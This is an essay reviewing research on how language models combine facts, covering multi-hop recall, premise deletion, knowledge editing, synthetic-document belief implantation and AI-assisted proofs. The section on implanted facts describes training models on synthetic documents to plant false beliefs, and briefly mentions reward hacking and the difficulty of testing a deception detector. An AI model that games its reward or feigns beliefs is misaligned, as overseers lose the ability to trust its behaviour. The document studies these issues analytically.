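The researchers tested the first half of this account by patching, which means copying activations from one run of the network into another. In a chained question, they replaced the activations for the bridge entity with those for the same entity from an unrelated single fact. In the Lennon example, this would be like taking the network's activations for Lennon from "the performer of Jealous Guy" and inserting them into the question about "Imagine". Early in training, the replacement usually made the network answer incorrectly. Later in training, the network usually still answered correctly, which means it had come to represent an entity in much the same way in chained questions and single facts.

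The timing of this change fits the test results. Patches from practised facts began to work as the network learned to answer new chains of practised facts. Patches from unpractised facts began to work later, as the network learned to answer chains that start with an unpractised fact. Accuracy dropped when the researchers inserted random noise instead, so the network was relying on the activations at that point.

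For the second half, the researchers checked whether a linear formula could predict the final layer's activations from those at layer 5. It predicted them almost perfectly for single facts, as one would expect if the upper layers only convert a finished answer into a word, but did much worse for chained questions. In a more direct test, they trained only the upper layers on the unpractised facts, presented as activations instead of words, and included no chains. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of chain that had failed. I find this the most convincing evidence in the study, because the training supplied only the practice that, according to the explanation, the upper layers had missed.

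### Running the same layers twice

Looping removes the need for this extra training. In the looped network, layers 5 to 8 share the parameters of layers 1 to 4, so activations go through the same four layers twice, with the same facts available each time. Sharing parameters also pushes the network to represent the bridge entity, halfway through, in the same form as when it reads that entity as an input word. On a scale where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, the ordinary network scored about 0 and the looped one 0.81.

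Looping also helped, though less, with sentences based on real facts from Wikidata. A looped network of the same type answered 79% of the chains in which only the second fact was unpractised, and 66% of those in which both facts were. Wang and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that sharing parameters between layers would help, and *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that sharing does help in a world with the same number of facts and chains.

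Other experiments have been less successful. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a looped transformer that remained far from perfect, especially on entities that never appeared in a training chain. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used a similar world with two separate groups of 500 entities and took all the training chains from one group. Their plain looped network correctly answered at most 1.2% of the chains in the other group. However, they trained it on only two chains for each fact in the first group, versus about seven in Wang's design, and they note that a looped network may succeed with many more.

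Zhang and Chen then built looped networks that turn the result of the first run back into the representation of a word before the second run starts. This is similar to writing down the bridge entity and reading it back, but it happens inside the network. Two of their three designs answered almost every chain in the second group when trained only on the final answers. Commercial models learn to predict every token, and with that training the best design reached 78% on average and then got worse, even though it could still recall both facts. Looping lets a network reuse a fact, but the network still has to learn to do so and keep doing it. If OpenAI did use loops in GPT-6 Astra, they probably aren't the whole reason for its longer chains.

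### Longer chains need more practice and more layers

With more hops, the main problem becomes the amount of training needed. Yao and colleagues report that the data requirement grows exponentially. In their experiments, each extra hop multiplied the number of chained training questions a network needed by about ten. In a smaller world with 250 entities and 10 relations, the three-hop task took 5 times as many questions as the two-hop task, and the four-hop task took 20 times as many as the two-hop task.

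Much of the increase came from learning the hardest task all at once. A network trained first on two-hop questions, then with three-hop and later four-hop questions added, needed only 5 times the two-hop number to learn four hops, instead of 100 times. Mixing in the easy questions from the start helped much less. The gradual order seems to let the network build the first look-up in its early layers and then add the later ones on top.

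More hops also require more layers. Yao and colleagues replaced parts of the activations in a network that had learned four hops, and measured how much each replacement reduced the probability of the right answer. Replacing the first bridge entity had the most effect in layer 1, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the later ones in deeper layers. The network was looking up one entity after another, and each lookup took up some of its depth.

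They also proved that the required depth grows at least in proportion to the number of hops, for some sets of relations and provided that attention doesn't depend on the starting entity. If L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the bits of precision, d the width of the network and H the number of attention heads, then:

L ≥ k ÷ (8pdH)

The small GPT-2 design they used has a width of 768 and 12 heads. Assuming 16 bits of precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only when a chain has more than a million hops. The formula supports the claim that depth must eventually grow linearly with the number of hops, but the evidence that four hops use several layers comes from the experiment.

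### Invented facts in the prompt

All of these networks had to recall the facts from their parameters. *Physics of Language Models*, posted in November 2026, describes a test that puts the invented facts in the prompt, so the model only has to connect them. The task is seven sentences long. The first three give the birth years of three people with random names, and the next three each say that a new person was born in the same year as one of them. The model then has to give the birth year of one of the new people.

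The models had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, and most had trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Only the largest transformers did clearly better than random guessing, which is right a third of the time. When the experimenter spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the statements, most of their advantage over guessing disappeared. They still found a directly stated birth year almost every time, so the failures came from the extra reasoning step rather than an inability to find the facts.

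This shows that a model doesn't automatically combine two facts when given both. The task tests what ordinary web text teaches, since the models had no later training in reasoning or following instructions. The paper recommends putting simple reasoning examples into the training text early, before a model has absorbed most of its knowledge, which fits the importance of practice in the smaller networks.

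### Are fine-tuned facts a fair proxy?

A success with invented facts is strong evidence that a model can join facts, but a failure is less clear evidence about the facts that a model learned in its main training, or pretraining. Balesni and colleagues defend comparing the two kinds of facts. They used many wordings of each invented fact, and the models could use the facts in written reasoning, so the models had learned more than particular sentences. Other researchers have also found the reversal curse in pretrained models, which suggests that the two kinds of training store facts in similar ways. But Balesni and colleagues also point out that each of their bridge entities appeared in only two facts and at most one chained question, whereas a real country or programming language appears in many contexts.

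In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) argues that fine-tuning causes much of the failure. He fine-tuned models on new facts about real things, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan, and asked for the head of state of that person's country. Before fine-tuning, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters correctly answered a little over half of such questions about the original facts. Afterward, they could repeat the new facts but answered only about 30% of the questions correctly. Their activations for "the country she is a citizen of" were still about as far from those for "Japan" as before. When Shi replaced them with the model's activations for the word "Japan", one model's accuracy on a fill-in version of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%. The model could still get from a country to its head of state, but fine-tuning had taught it to output "Japan"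 without changing the activations this second step uses.

Shi's result fits the suggestion by Balesni and colleagues about the two roles of a bridge entity, but it applies to bridge entities that the model already knows. Hay exists only in the fine-tuning text, so the model has no earlier representation of her to copy. A model may need to meet an entity in many contexts before it has a representation that a second hop can use. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) gives further support for this. Adding training examples that map each entity to itself was enough to let small transformers answer chains of unpractised facts, and tests on real language suggested that pretraining already gives large models something similar. The paper also found that small transformers tend to reach these answers by a shortcut rather than step by step, so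 not every success of this kind involves two look-ups.

Practice may also explain why the question about Nadia's favourite language was easier than the one about Russ's spouse. "The creator of Scala" could well have been the second hop of many combinations in Llama's pretraining text, while the invented fact about Nadia only had to serve as the first hop. Ordinary small networks can learn this mixed case. If this explanation is right, models should usually fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one, which Balesni and colleagues did not test. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since Johnston and colleagues' networks also needed practice with the first fact.

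Learning facts in pretraining doesn't by itself remove the difficulty of combining them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, the models that failed to give a friend's birthday had learned the facts in pretraining but had never seen them combined. If practice at combining facts matters more than when a model learns them, invented facts are a poor proxy for famous facts, which writers combine in many ways, but invented facts may be a fairly good proxy for obscure facts that the training text mentions a few times and never connects to anything else.

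## Removing or changing a premise

In the experiments with invented facts, testers add a premise and look for a new conclusion. They can also remove or change a premise behind a conclusion the model already reaches. If the model reaches the conclusion because of that premise, it should drop the conclusion when the premise is removed and revise it when the premise is changed. The student who understood the proof about n² + 3n passed this kind of test when she saw that the odd case fails for n² + 4n.

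A premise can be necessary in two senses. It is logically necessary if the conclusion doesn't follow from the other premises. It is behaviourally necessary for a model if the model answers correctly with the premise and incorrectly without it. Suppose a prompt states that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, then asks who the spouse of the song's performer was. Without the first statement, the text no longer connects the song to anyone, so the statement is logically necessary. But a model that learned in training who performed "Imagine" will still answer "Yoko Ono", so the statement isn't behaviourally necessary for that model.

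### Deleting the evidence for one hop

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, measure this with the Behavioural Necessity Rate, or BNR. A model first answers a set of multi-hop questions with all the relevant text in the prompt. For each question it gets right, the tester deletes the evidence for one hop, asks again, restores the text and does the same for the next hop. The BNR is the average share of these deletions that cost the model its answer:

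BNR = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/hᵢ) Σⱼ (1 − Dᵢⱼ)

N is the number of questions the model answers correctly with the full text, and hᵢ is the number of hops in question i. Dᵢⱼ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without the evidence for hop j, and 0 if it doesn't. Here are three invented questions:

| Question | Hops | Answer with the full text | Deletions that cost the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
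| A | 2 | Right | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 4 | Right | 1 | 1/4 |
| C | 3 | Wrong | Not tested | Not counted |

The BNR is (1/2 + 1/4) ÷ 2, or 37.5%. Pooling the six deletions would give 2/6, or 33%, because question B would then count twice as much as question A. Question C is excluded because the model didn't answer it correctly in the first place.

Tao and colleagues applied the measure to three widely used sets of multi-hop questions and averaged the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of unrelated text.

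| Dataset | BNR | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, unrelated text deleted | Accuracy, one hop deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |

Deleting unrelated text made almost no difference, so the models weren't failing merely because the prompt had gaps. But even on MuSiQue, correct answers stayed correct after nearly three quarters of the deletions. Two other datasets had BNRs of only 43.5% and 48.9%, even though their makers had added misleading chains of facts to make shortcuts harder.

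### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions so that a model would need every hop to answer them. They first replaced the people, works and places in each chain with invented ones. In their example, a manuscript called *Winter Letters*, by the son of Evan Hale, is on display at Harbor Museum. They also split some facts in two, so that one sentence might list the manuscript as entry E7 in a catalogue and another might give the place where E7 is on display.

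Invented names alone don't force a model to use the whole chain. If the text mentions only one museum with a manuscript, a model can name that museum without working out who wrote what. The researchers therefore added complete competing chains. For example, Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum, so the model has to use the family relationship to choose between the museums.

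The average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. The new questions were harder, but the three models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of them correctly with the full text. BNR rose about as much on questions that a model got right in both versions, so the rise doesn't come from comparing different sets of questions. About two thirds of the models' wrong answers were the end of a competing path.

Part of the increase comes from the invented names. The answer is now a name that exists only in the prompt, and deleting the last hop usually deletes that name, so the model cannot give it. If deleting the last hop always stops the model from giving the answer, this alone produces a BNR of about 41%, given the mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions.

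A smaller experiment on 73 of the questions helps separate this effect from the others. The average BNR was 23.3% for the original questions, 57.9% with rewritten evidence but no competing paths, and 91.3% with the competing paths as well. After allowing for the last hop, 57.9% means that deleting an earlier hop stopped the model from reaching its answer only about 30% of the time, compared with about 85% when there were competing paths. Even with names it had never seen, a model could often skip the earlier hops when the text offered only one plausible answer, so recall can't fully explain the low rates on ordinary questions.

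Competing paths were much harder for older models. On the same 73 questions, average accuracy fell from 65.5% to 19.5% for six older models, including GPT-4o, and from 94.9% to 82.8% for the three newer ones. A test with many shortcuts had therefore hidden much of the difference between the two groups.

### What the rate measures

A low BNR shows that a correct answer on that test is poor evidence that the model used the text for every hop, but it doesn't show that the model failed to reason. If the sentence about "Imagine" is removed, a model might recall that Lennon performed the song and combine this with the sentence about his spouse. It has still joined two facts, one from its parameters and one from the prompt. A model that knows more will tend to have a lower BNR on questions about the real world, even if it is no worse at reasoning. On 81 questions from the FRAMES set, the three models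 scored about 98% with the full text, and their BNR was only 6.6 to 8.1%.

Even a high BNR doesn't establish that a model understands an inference. A proof checker would score very well on a similar test because it rejects a proof when a line that a later step needs is deleted, but it understands nothing by Hamami and Morris's standard. A model could likewise answer every rebuilt question by matching names from sentence to sentence. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the BNR doesn't measure whether the model used a hop internally. It can show that an answer depends on each piece of evidence, but not that the model sees what each piece contributes.

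### Changing a premise in the prompt

Changing the facts in a text, instead of deleting them, can show whether a model follows the new premise. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in the openings of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics with invented ones, keeping the relations between them. If a text said that fourteen casualties included nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Nine models answered the same kinds of questions about both versions.

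All nine models did worse on reasoning questions about the invented versions of the articles. A small model had the largest drop, 15.7 percentage points, on questions that required inference but no arithmetic or dates. However, the models rarely gave the answer that would have been right for the real article, so recall doesn't explain most of their mistakes. The three smallest models in the Olmo and GPT-OSS families also scored 6 to 9 points lower on questions whose answers were stated in the text, about the same drop as on the reasoning questions. Unfamiliar names may therefore make a text harder to read, apart from any effect on reasoning.

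Models also respond differently to a missing premise and a false one. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four models school mathematics problems containing a premise that the source text didn't support. When the premise gave the models something to calculate with, such as a made-up price, they were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to point out the problem than when it didn't, and 1.5 to 2.3 times as likely to commit to an answer. A model that can detect a missing premise may therefore still accept a false one in its place. But the models weren't told to reject unsupported premises, and Madiraju accepts that they may have been reasoning from the premises they were given.

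Models have the most difficulty using a changed premise when it conflicts with a stored fact but the rest of the chain depends on other stored facts. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses the premise that Paris is in Italy. To work out a consequence, a model has to ignore the stored location of Paris and still use stored facts about Italy. The models tested had difficulty doing both. *CRiT-QA* (2026) found that replacing the supporting paragraphs with counterfactual ones lowered scores even when the prompt contained the whole chain.

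### Editing a fact in the parameters

Knowledge editing changes a fact inside the network by adjusting a small part of its parameters. For example, an edit can change the model's output for the United Kingdom's prime minister from "Boris Johnson" to "Rishi Sunak". ROME, an influential early method, changes the feed-forward part of one layer. MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit is a later, broadly similar method.

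The first tests checked that the edited model gave the new fact, including for reworded questions, and that unrelated facts stayed the same. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also tested the consequences of the new fact. For example, if the prime minister changes, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" changes too. After being edited with ROME, a small model called GPT-J gave the new facts 88.3% of the time but correctly answered only 7.4% of the questions about consequences, compared with 40.5% before the edits. Writing out the steps raised the edited model's score from 7.4% to 19.9%. The scoring was generous, since a model had to answer only one of three wordings of each question correctly.

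In the same year, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, published RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits with six kinds of follow-up question. One of their edits gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The editing methods of the time often failed to carry such changes through, and simply stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. *SUIT* (2025) reports how AlphaEdit does on 100 edits about well-known subjects:

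| What the question tests | Example | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact in reverse, or another logical consequence | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 21% |
| A chain that starts with the edited fact | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | 48% |
| A chain that ends with the edited fact | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0% |
| The edited fact under another name | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | 100% |
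| Other answers to the same question | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | 100% |
| Facts the edit shouldn't affect | Who is Prince's mother? | 60% |

The difference between the two kinds of chain matches the results for small transformers, which could use an unpractised fact as the first hop but not as the last. The network has likewise had no practice at reaching an edited fact from another fact. The score of zero is striking because, when the edited fact is the last hop, the answer is the name that the edit inserted. MEMIT and SUIT's own method also scored zero on these chains.

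Other questions may be too easy for the same reason. *PropMEND* (2025) found that the answers to 31.9% of the follow-up questions in its test set appeared word for word in the edited fact. A model could get these right by repeating the new name whenever the subject came up, without inferring anything.

More recent results are similar. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) made a long series of edits to Llama 3.1 8B with AlphaEdit. The model then gave 69.5% of the new facts correctly but only 8.6% of their consequences. They also tested keeping the new facts as text outside the network and adding the relevant ones to the prompt. With this method, a model trained to reason in writing gave 45.3% of the consequences correctly, compared with 7.6% with AlphaEdit.

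Reasoning in writing can even undo an edit. Ren and colleagues describe models that produced the new fact as their next word, then returned to the old one as they reasoned, or made up an explanation to reconcile the two. *CRANE* (2026) reports that reasoning models that work with images as well as text also tend to produce arguments against an edit. In one sense this is reasonable, because the edit changed only one of many connected facts, and the others still fit the old version.

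Some failures may also come from damage. Ren and colleagues point out that a network's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the same small change can be negligible in one direction and enormous in another. They measure its relative size as:

R = √n · |c| ÷ σ

Here c is the change that an edit makes along a direction, and σ/√n is the typical size of the activations along it in a sample of n inputs. A change of 0.01 is one thousandth of the typical size if that size is 10, but ten times the typical size if it is 0.001. With several editing methods, models generally performed worse when the relative change was larger, though Ren and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis to test. After 100 edits with ROME, one model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell almost to zero. A model this damaged will fail questions about consequences even if it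 could connect the facts before the edits, so its failure is weak evidence about the original model.

### Supplying the same facts in two ways

How well a model reasons with new facts depends on whether they are stated in the prompt or added by fine-tuning. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on questions such as where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. They identified which of the necessary facts each model lacked or had out of date, then supplied them by each method. To pass, a model had to answer correctly and include every necessary fact in its written reasoning.

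| Model | No new facts | Facts in the prompt | Facts added by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3% | 77.7% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | 12.7% |

Both Qwen models could usually work out the consequences of a new fact when they could read it, but fine-tuning on the same facts hardly helped. The Llama model did badly either way. It gave the right answer 32.6% of the time with no new facts but passed only 12.5% of the time. Feng and colleagues suggest that some of its correct answers were coincidences. For example, a model might use a former president instead of the current one and still be right, because their spouses were born in the same place.

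Supplying missing facts in the prompt also has limits. When the prompt contained the facts for 500 questions at once, Qwen-3 1.7B passed only 22.2% of the time, while GPT-4.1 mini stayed at 70.8%. The larger model could still pick out the premises that mattered for each question, which is part of using a premise rather than just storing it.

### Facts implanted with synthetic documents

A fact that a model learns from thousands of varied documents may behave more like the rest of its knowledge. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers describe a world in which some false claim is true, have a language model turn the description into news articles, textbook pages and other documents, and train the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 such documents per claim mixed with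 as many ordinary web pages. They also tried AlphaEdit and the most convincing prompts they could write.

One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked models to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. None of these requests states the claim, but a model that treats it as true should respond to them differently. Models trained on documents usually did, as did prompted models, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. Training on paraphrases of the description worked less well than training on varied documents.

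Prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged, but the models trained on documents usually defended it. They kept it even when told that they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. A Qwen model trained this way was almost unaffected by longer reasoning, unlike the edited models that reasoned their way back to the old fact.

These results are the best evidence that a new premise can affect distant conclusions through a model's parameters. But the descriptions used to write the documents included some of the claim's consequences, so the documents may have stated a few that the researchers later asked about. Searching the documents for those consequences, like the search for shared documents used to build SOCRATES, would show how often a model could have recalled a consequence instead of inferring it.

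The method also worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, instead of an inverse square law, applied the cube law when solving physics problems and even when estimating how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the cube law, it identified the law as false, so the training had changed some of the model's conclusions without replacing the knowledge that contradicts the premise.

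An implanted claim may not change a model's later behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to stop a model that learns to reward hack from also behaving badly in other ways, but they didn't. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model trained on such documents may be playing a role, and that telling whether it believes an implanted claim is as hard as telling whether it believes anything else.

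### Consequences that people miss

People also miss the consequences of what they learn. Someone may hear that a colleague has moved from London to Leeds, and a week later invite him to a quick lunch in London. We wouldn't say she doesn't understand what moving house involves. If people can understand a premise and still miss a consequence, a model that misses a distant consequence may also understand the premise.

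This is a good objection to any test that depends on a model noticing a consequence unprompted, such as the question about a bakery's maintenance budget. It is weaker against MQuAKE, whose questions are directly about the consequence. If a friend asked the woman whether her colleague could easily get to lunch from his new home, she would see her mistake at once. GPT-J still failed four in five chained questions when it could write out its steps. Its failure is more like that of Ryle's man with the memorised road distances than like an ordinary lapse.

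A model may fail to draw consequences from an edited fact because of how the edit put the fact into the network. People don't learn facts by having their neurons altered directly. A fairer test would first put the changed premise in the prompt and ask for the consequence. If the model fails, it has trouble with the inference or with accepting the premise. If it passes but fails after an edit, as both Qwen models did after fine-tuning, it can make the inference but can't use the newly stored fact in it. Calling both failures a lack of understanding would hide this difference.

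The tester also has to choose consequences that follow from the changed premise. A footballer who joins a club in another country probably moves there, but he doesn't have to. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or some other feature of that world might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues wrote detailed descriptions partly to settle such questions in advance.

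Finally, a good test should include conclusions that shouldn't change. Someone who learns that cakes bake at 450°F should reconsider how long they take, but not what flour costs. Models edited with AlphaEdit correctly answered only 60% of the questions about facts that an edit shouldn't affect, so some edits changed answers they should have left alone. To revise only the right conclusions, a model has to be sensitive to which ones depend on the premise.

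## Joining, explaining and applying the steps of a written derivation

A model that writes out its reasoning can take more steps than the few that fit into one pass through its layers, so it can build long derivations, including proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before. These proofs are the strongest evidence against the view that models only store facts, because a model can't recall a proof that its training text didn't contain.

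### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. According to the conjecture, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line in the complex plane, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

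A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's shared library, states the hypothesis properly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran his own checks on both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and both passed.

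The proof can't have come from memory either. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions one rival attempt, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, but it takes a different route and, by Masullo's account, is far from ready. Many of the ingredients are older, and Rubinstein has compiled a list of the published results that the Lean code uses. Claude may well have recalled those results, but it couldn't have recalled how to combine them.

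How much of that work Claude did alone is less clear. Alpöge guided the approach until, as Mowshowitz quotes him, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A checker that rejects bad steps also makes trial and error possible, but blind trial and error wouldn't be enough. Ten plausible choices at each of 100 points give 10¹⁰⁰ routes, and Rubinstein found that the theorems depend on almost 1.5 million Lean declarations (definitions and proved statements). Alpöge and Claude must have been good at choosing useful intermediate aims, a skill that multi-hop questions don't test.

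None of this shows whether anyone grasps the plan. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which contain ideas that people can grasp, pass on and use. Mathematicians used to need the ideas before they could produce a long logical proof, but De Toffoli and Duede argue that AI has separated the two. They wrote about OpenAI's September 2026 proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, and made a similar complaint about the Riemann proof in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They conclude that a result nobody can follow isn't a real solution. This conclusion depends partly on what the word "solution" means, and it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem.

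People have begun to fill the gap. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide that deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. The guide reduces this inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so it covers the top level of the proof's plan and leaves most of the lower-level steps to the Lean code. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

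The finished proof is poor evidence of whether Claude itself grasped the plan, because readers can find a plan in a text that nobody planned. Questioning the model about the proof would be a better test, and a new proof is ideal for this because the model's training text contains no commentary on it. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini, which suggests that models can describe at least part of the plan, although he could correct whatever they wrote. Anthropic reports that after an earlier, smaller result about the zeta function, Claude offered to write up its findings as a paper, and two of the company's mathematicians studied the work to understand it. These cases aren't controlled tests, but they are better evidence than a good outline of a famous proof.

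### A counterexample that is easy to check

A proof can puzzle its readers even if it is short rather than 17 million lines long. A result from July 2026 on the Jacobian conjecture is an example. The conjecture is about maps that send each point to another point by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how the map scales volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone in a small region around any point. The conjecture was that a polynomial map with a non-zero constant determinant can also be undone as a whole.

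Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the map that refutes this in three dimensions, which mathematicians found using the AI model Fable. Writing x, y and z for the coordinates, it sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). It therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that point back to all three. A patient student can check all of this by hand.

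The map presented this way looks to Tao like "a massive miracle". The determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 non-constant coefficients, and all of them must be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He therefore thinks a brute-force search was unlikely to find the map. Other mathematicians later explained the example geometrically, and Tao rewrote their explanation for himself with as few "miracles" as he could. His version replaces ordinary three-dimensional space with an equivalent shape inside a five-dimensional space, but it still contains some remarkable coincidences.

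Tao calls this work digestion. It made the map seem less arbitrary but added no certainty, because he already knew that the conjecture was false. In *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that universities give academic credit for a good "motivated explanation" much as they do for a new proof, now that a proof no longer guarantees that somebody understands it.

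Even if the counterexample is new, some of the ideas behind it may have come from the model's training text, which outsiders can't search. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, quotes a co-author of a related paper. He had not known that a draft had been publicly available since January 2025, and his understanding is that AI models were later fed with it. He doesn't say in the quoted statement that the draft contained the counterexample.

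### When a model can do the steps but not the problem

Famous successes show what a model and its users can do at their best. Finding where ordinary written reasoning breaks down requires many problems and a way to tell a missing step from a failure to combine steps. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test for this, OracleLadder, in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*.

For each mathematics problem, a strong model, GPT-5.4, wrote a roadmap of intermediate results, or milestones. The model under test first tried each milestone separately. It then tried the whole problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus the correct answer to every milestone. It had eight attempts each time and succeeded if at least one was correct. A program, not a language model, checked the answers by comparing them symbolically.

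A longer prompt might help regardless of what it contains, so Wang, Ma and colleagues also tried a roadmap from another problem, general advice to break the problem into parts, and the right roadmap with wrong answers. The table shows how many problems two small Qwen models solved. One attempted the main set, and the other attempted problems from AIME, an American school competition, that it had previously failed.

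| Help given | Main set, of 354 | AIME, of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 2 |
| Roadmap from another problem | 78 | 5 |
| General advice | 96 | 5 |
| Right roadmap | 123 | 17 |
| Right roadmap, wrong answers | 119 | 14 |
| Right roadmap, right answers | 140 | 15 |

The roadmap helped only when it matched the problem. On the AIME problems, adding the right answers to it brought no further gain, and even wrong answers did little harm. These models mostly lacked information about which intermediate results to aim for.

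On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on which of six models was tested, the model could find every milestone on its own but still failed the whole problem at every level of help. This is a stricter version of the compositionality gap in multi-hop questions, because the model is given both the plan and the intermediate answers. GPT-5.5 then reviewed these failures and flagged 22–29% of them as grading errors, such as a correct answer that the grading program couldn't read. Excluding those lowers the range to 24–37%.

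Those percentages are weak evidence of how often models fail in general, because Wang, Ma and colleagues selected problems for this kind of failure. From an initial 2,000, they kept the problems that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had not fully solved in eight attempts, even though it had found each milestone at least once. The six models tested, none of them among the strongest of 2026, were three versions of that Qwen model, gpt-oss-20b, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

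The results also don't clearly show that the models failed to combine things they could do. Every roadmap ends with a step that turns the milestones into the final answer, and the researchers never tested that step separately because it would have revealed the answer. A model that has every milestone answer but still fails may find the last step too hard, or the roadmap may omit a step leading to it.

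Wang, Ma and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in 18 problems that they had judged to be failures of combination. Given the roadmap and the answers, another 8-billion-parameter model solved 16 of the 18 at least once. On one of the other two, the model found both milestones in all eight attempts, but it still failed the problem all eight times when given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts. So this failure does occur, but OracleLadder doesn't show that it is common.

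### Single steps of a formal proof

A proof checker removes most of the doubt about grading. Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *ProofGap*, took textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis and divided them into 26,116 steps, each stated in Lean. For each step, the model receives everything the solution has established up to that point and has to prove only the next claim. Xie and colleagues also asked models to prove the whole exercise from its original premises. They compared the two on 280 steps, each from a different exercise, with eight attempts at every task:

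| Model | Single steps proved | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |

A model's skill at proving single steps doesn't determine how well it builds a complete proof. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 246 of the 280 steps, but GPT-5.6 Sol proved 60 whole exercises and Opus 4.8 only 39. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far better on steps than Goedel-Prover, a small model specialised in formal proofs, but slightly worse on whole exercises.

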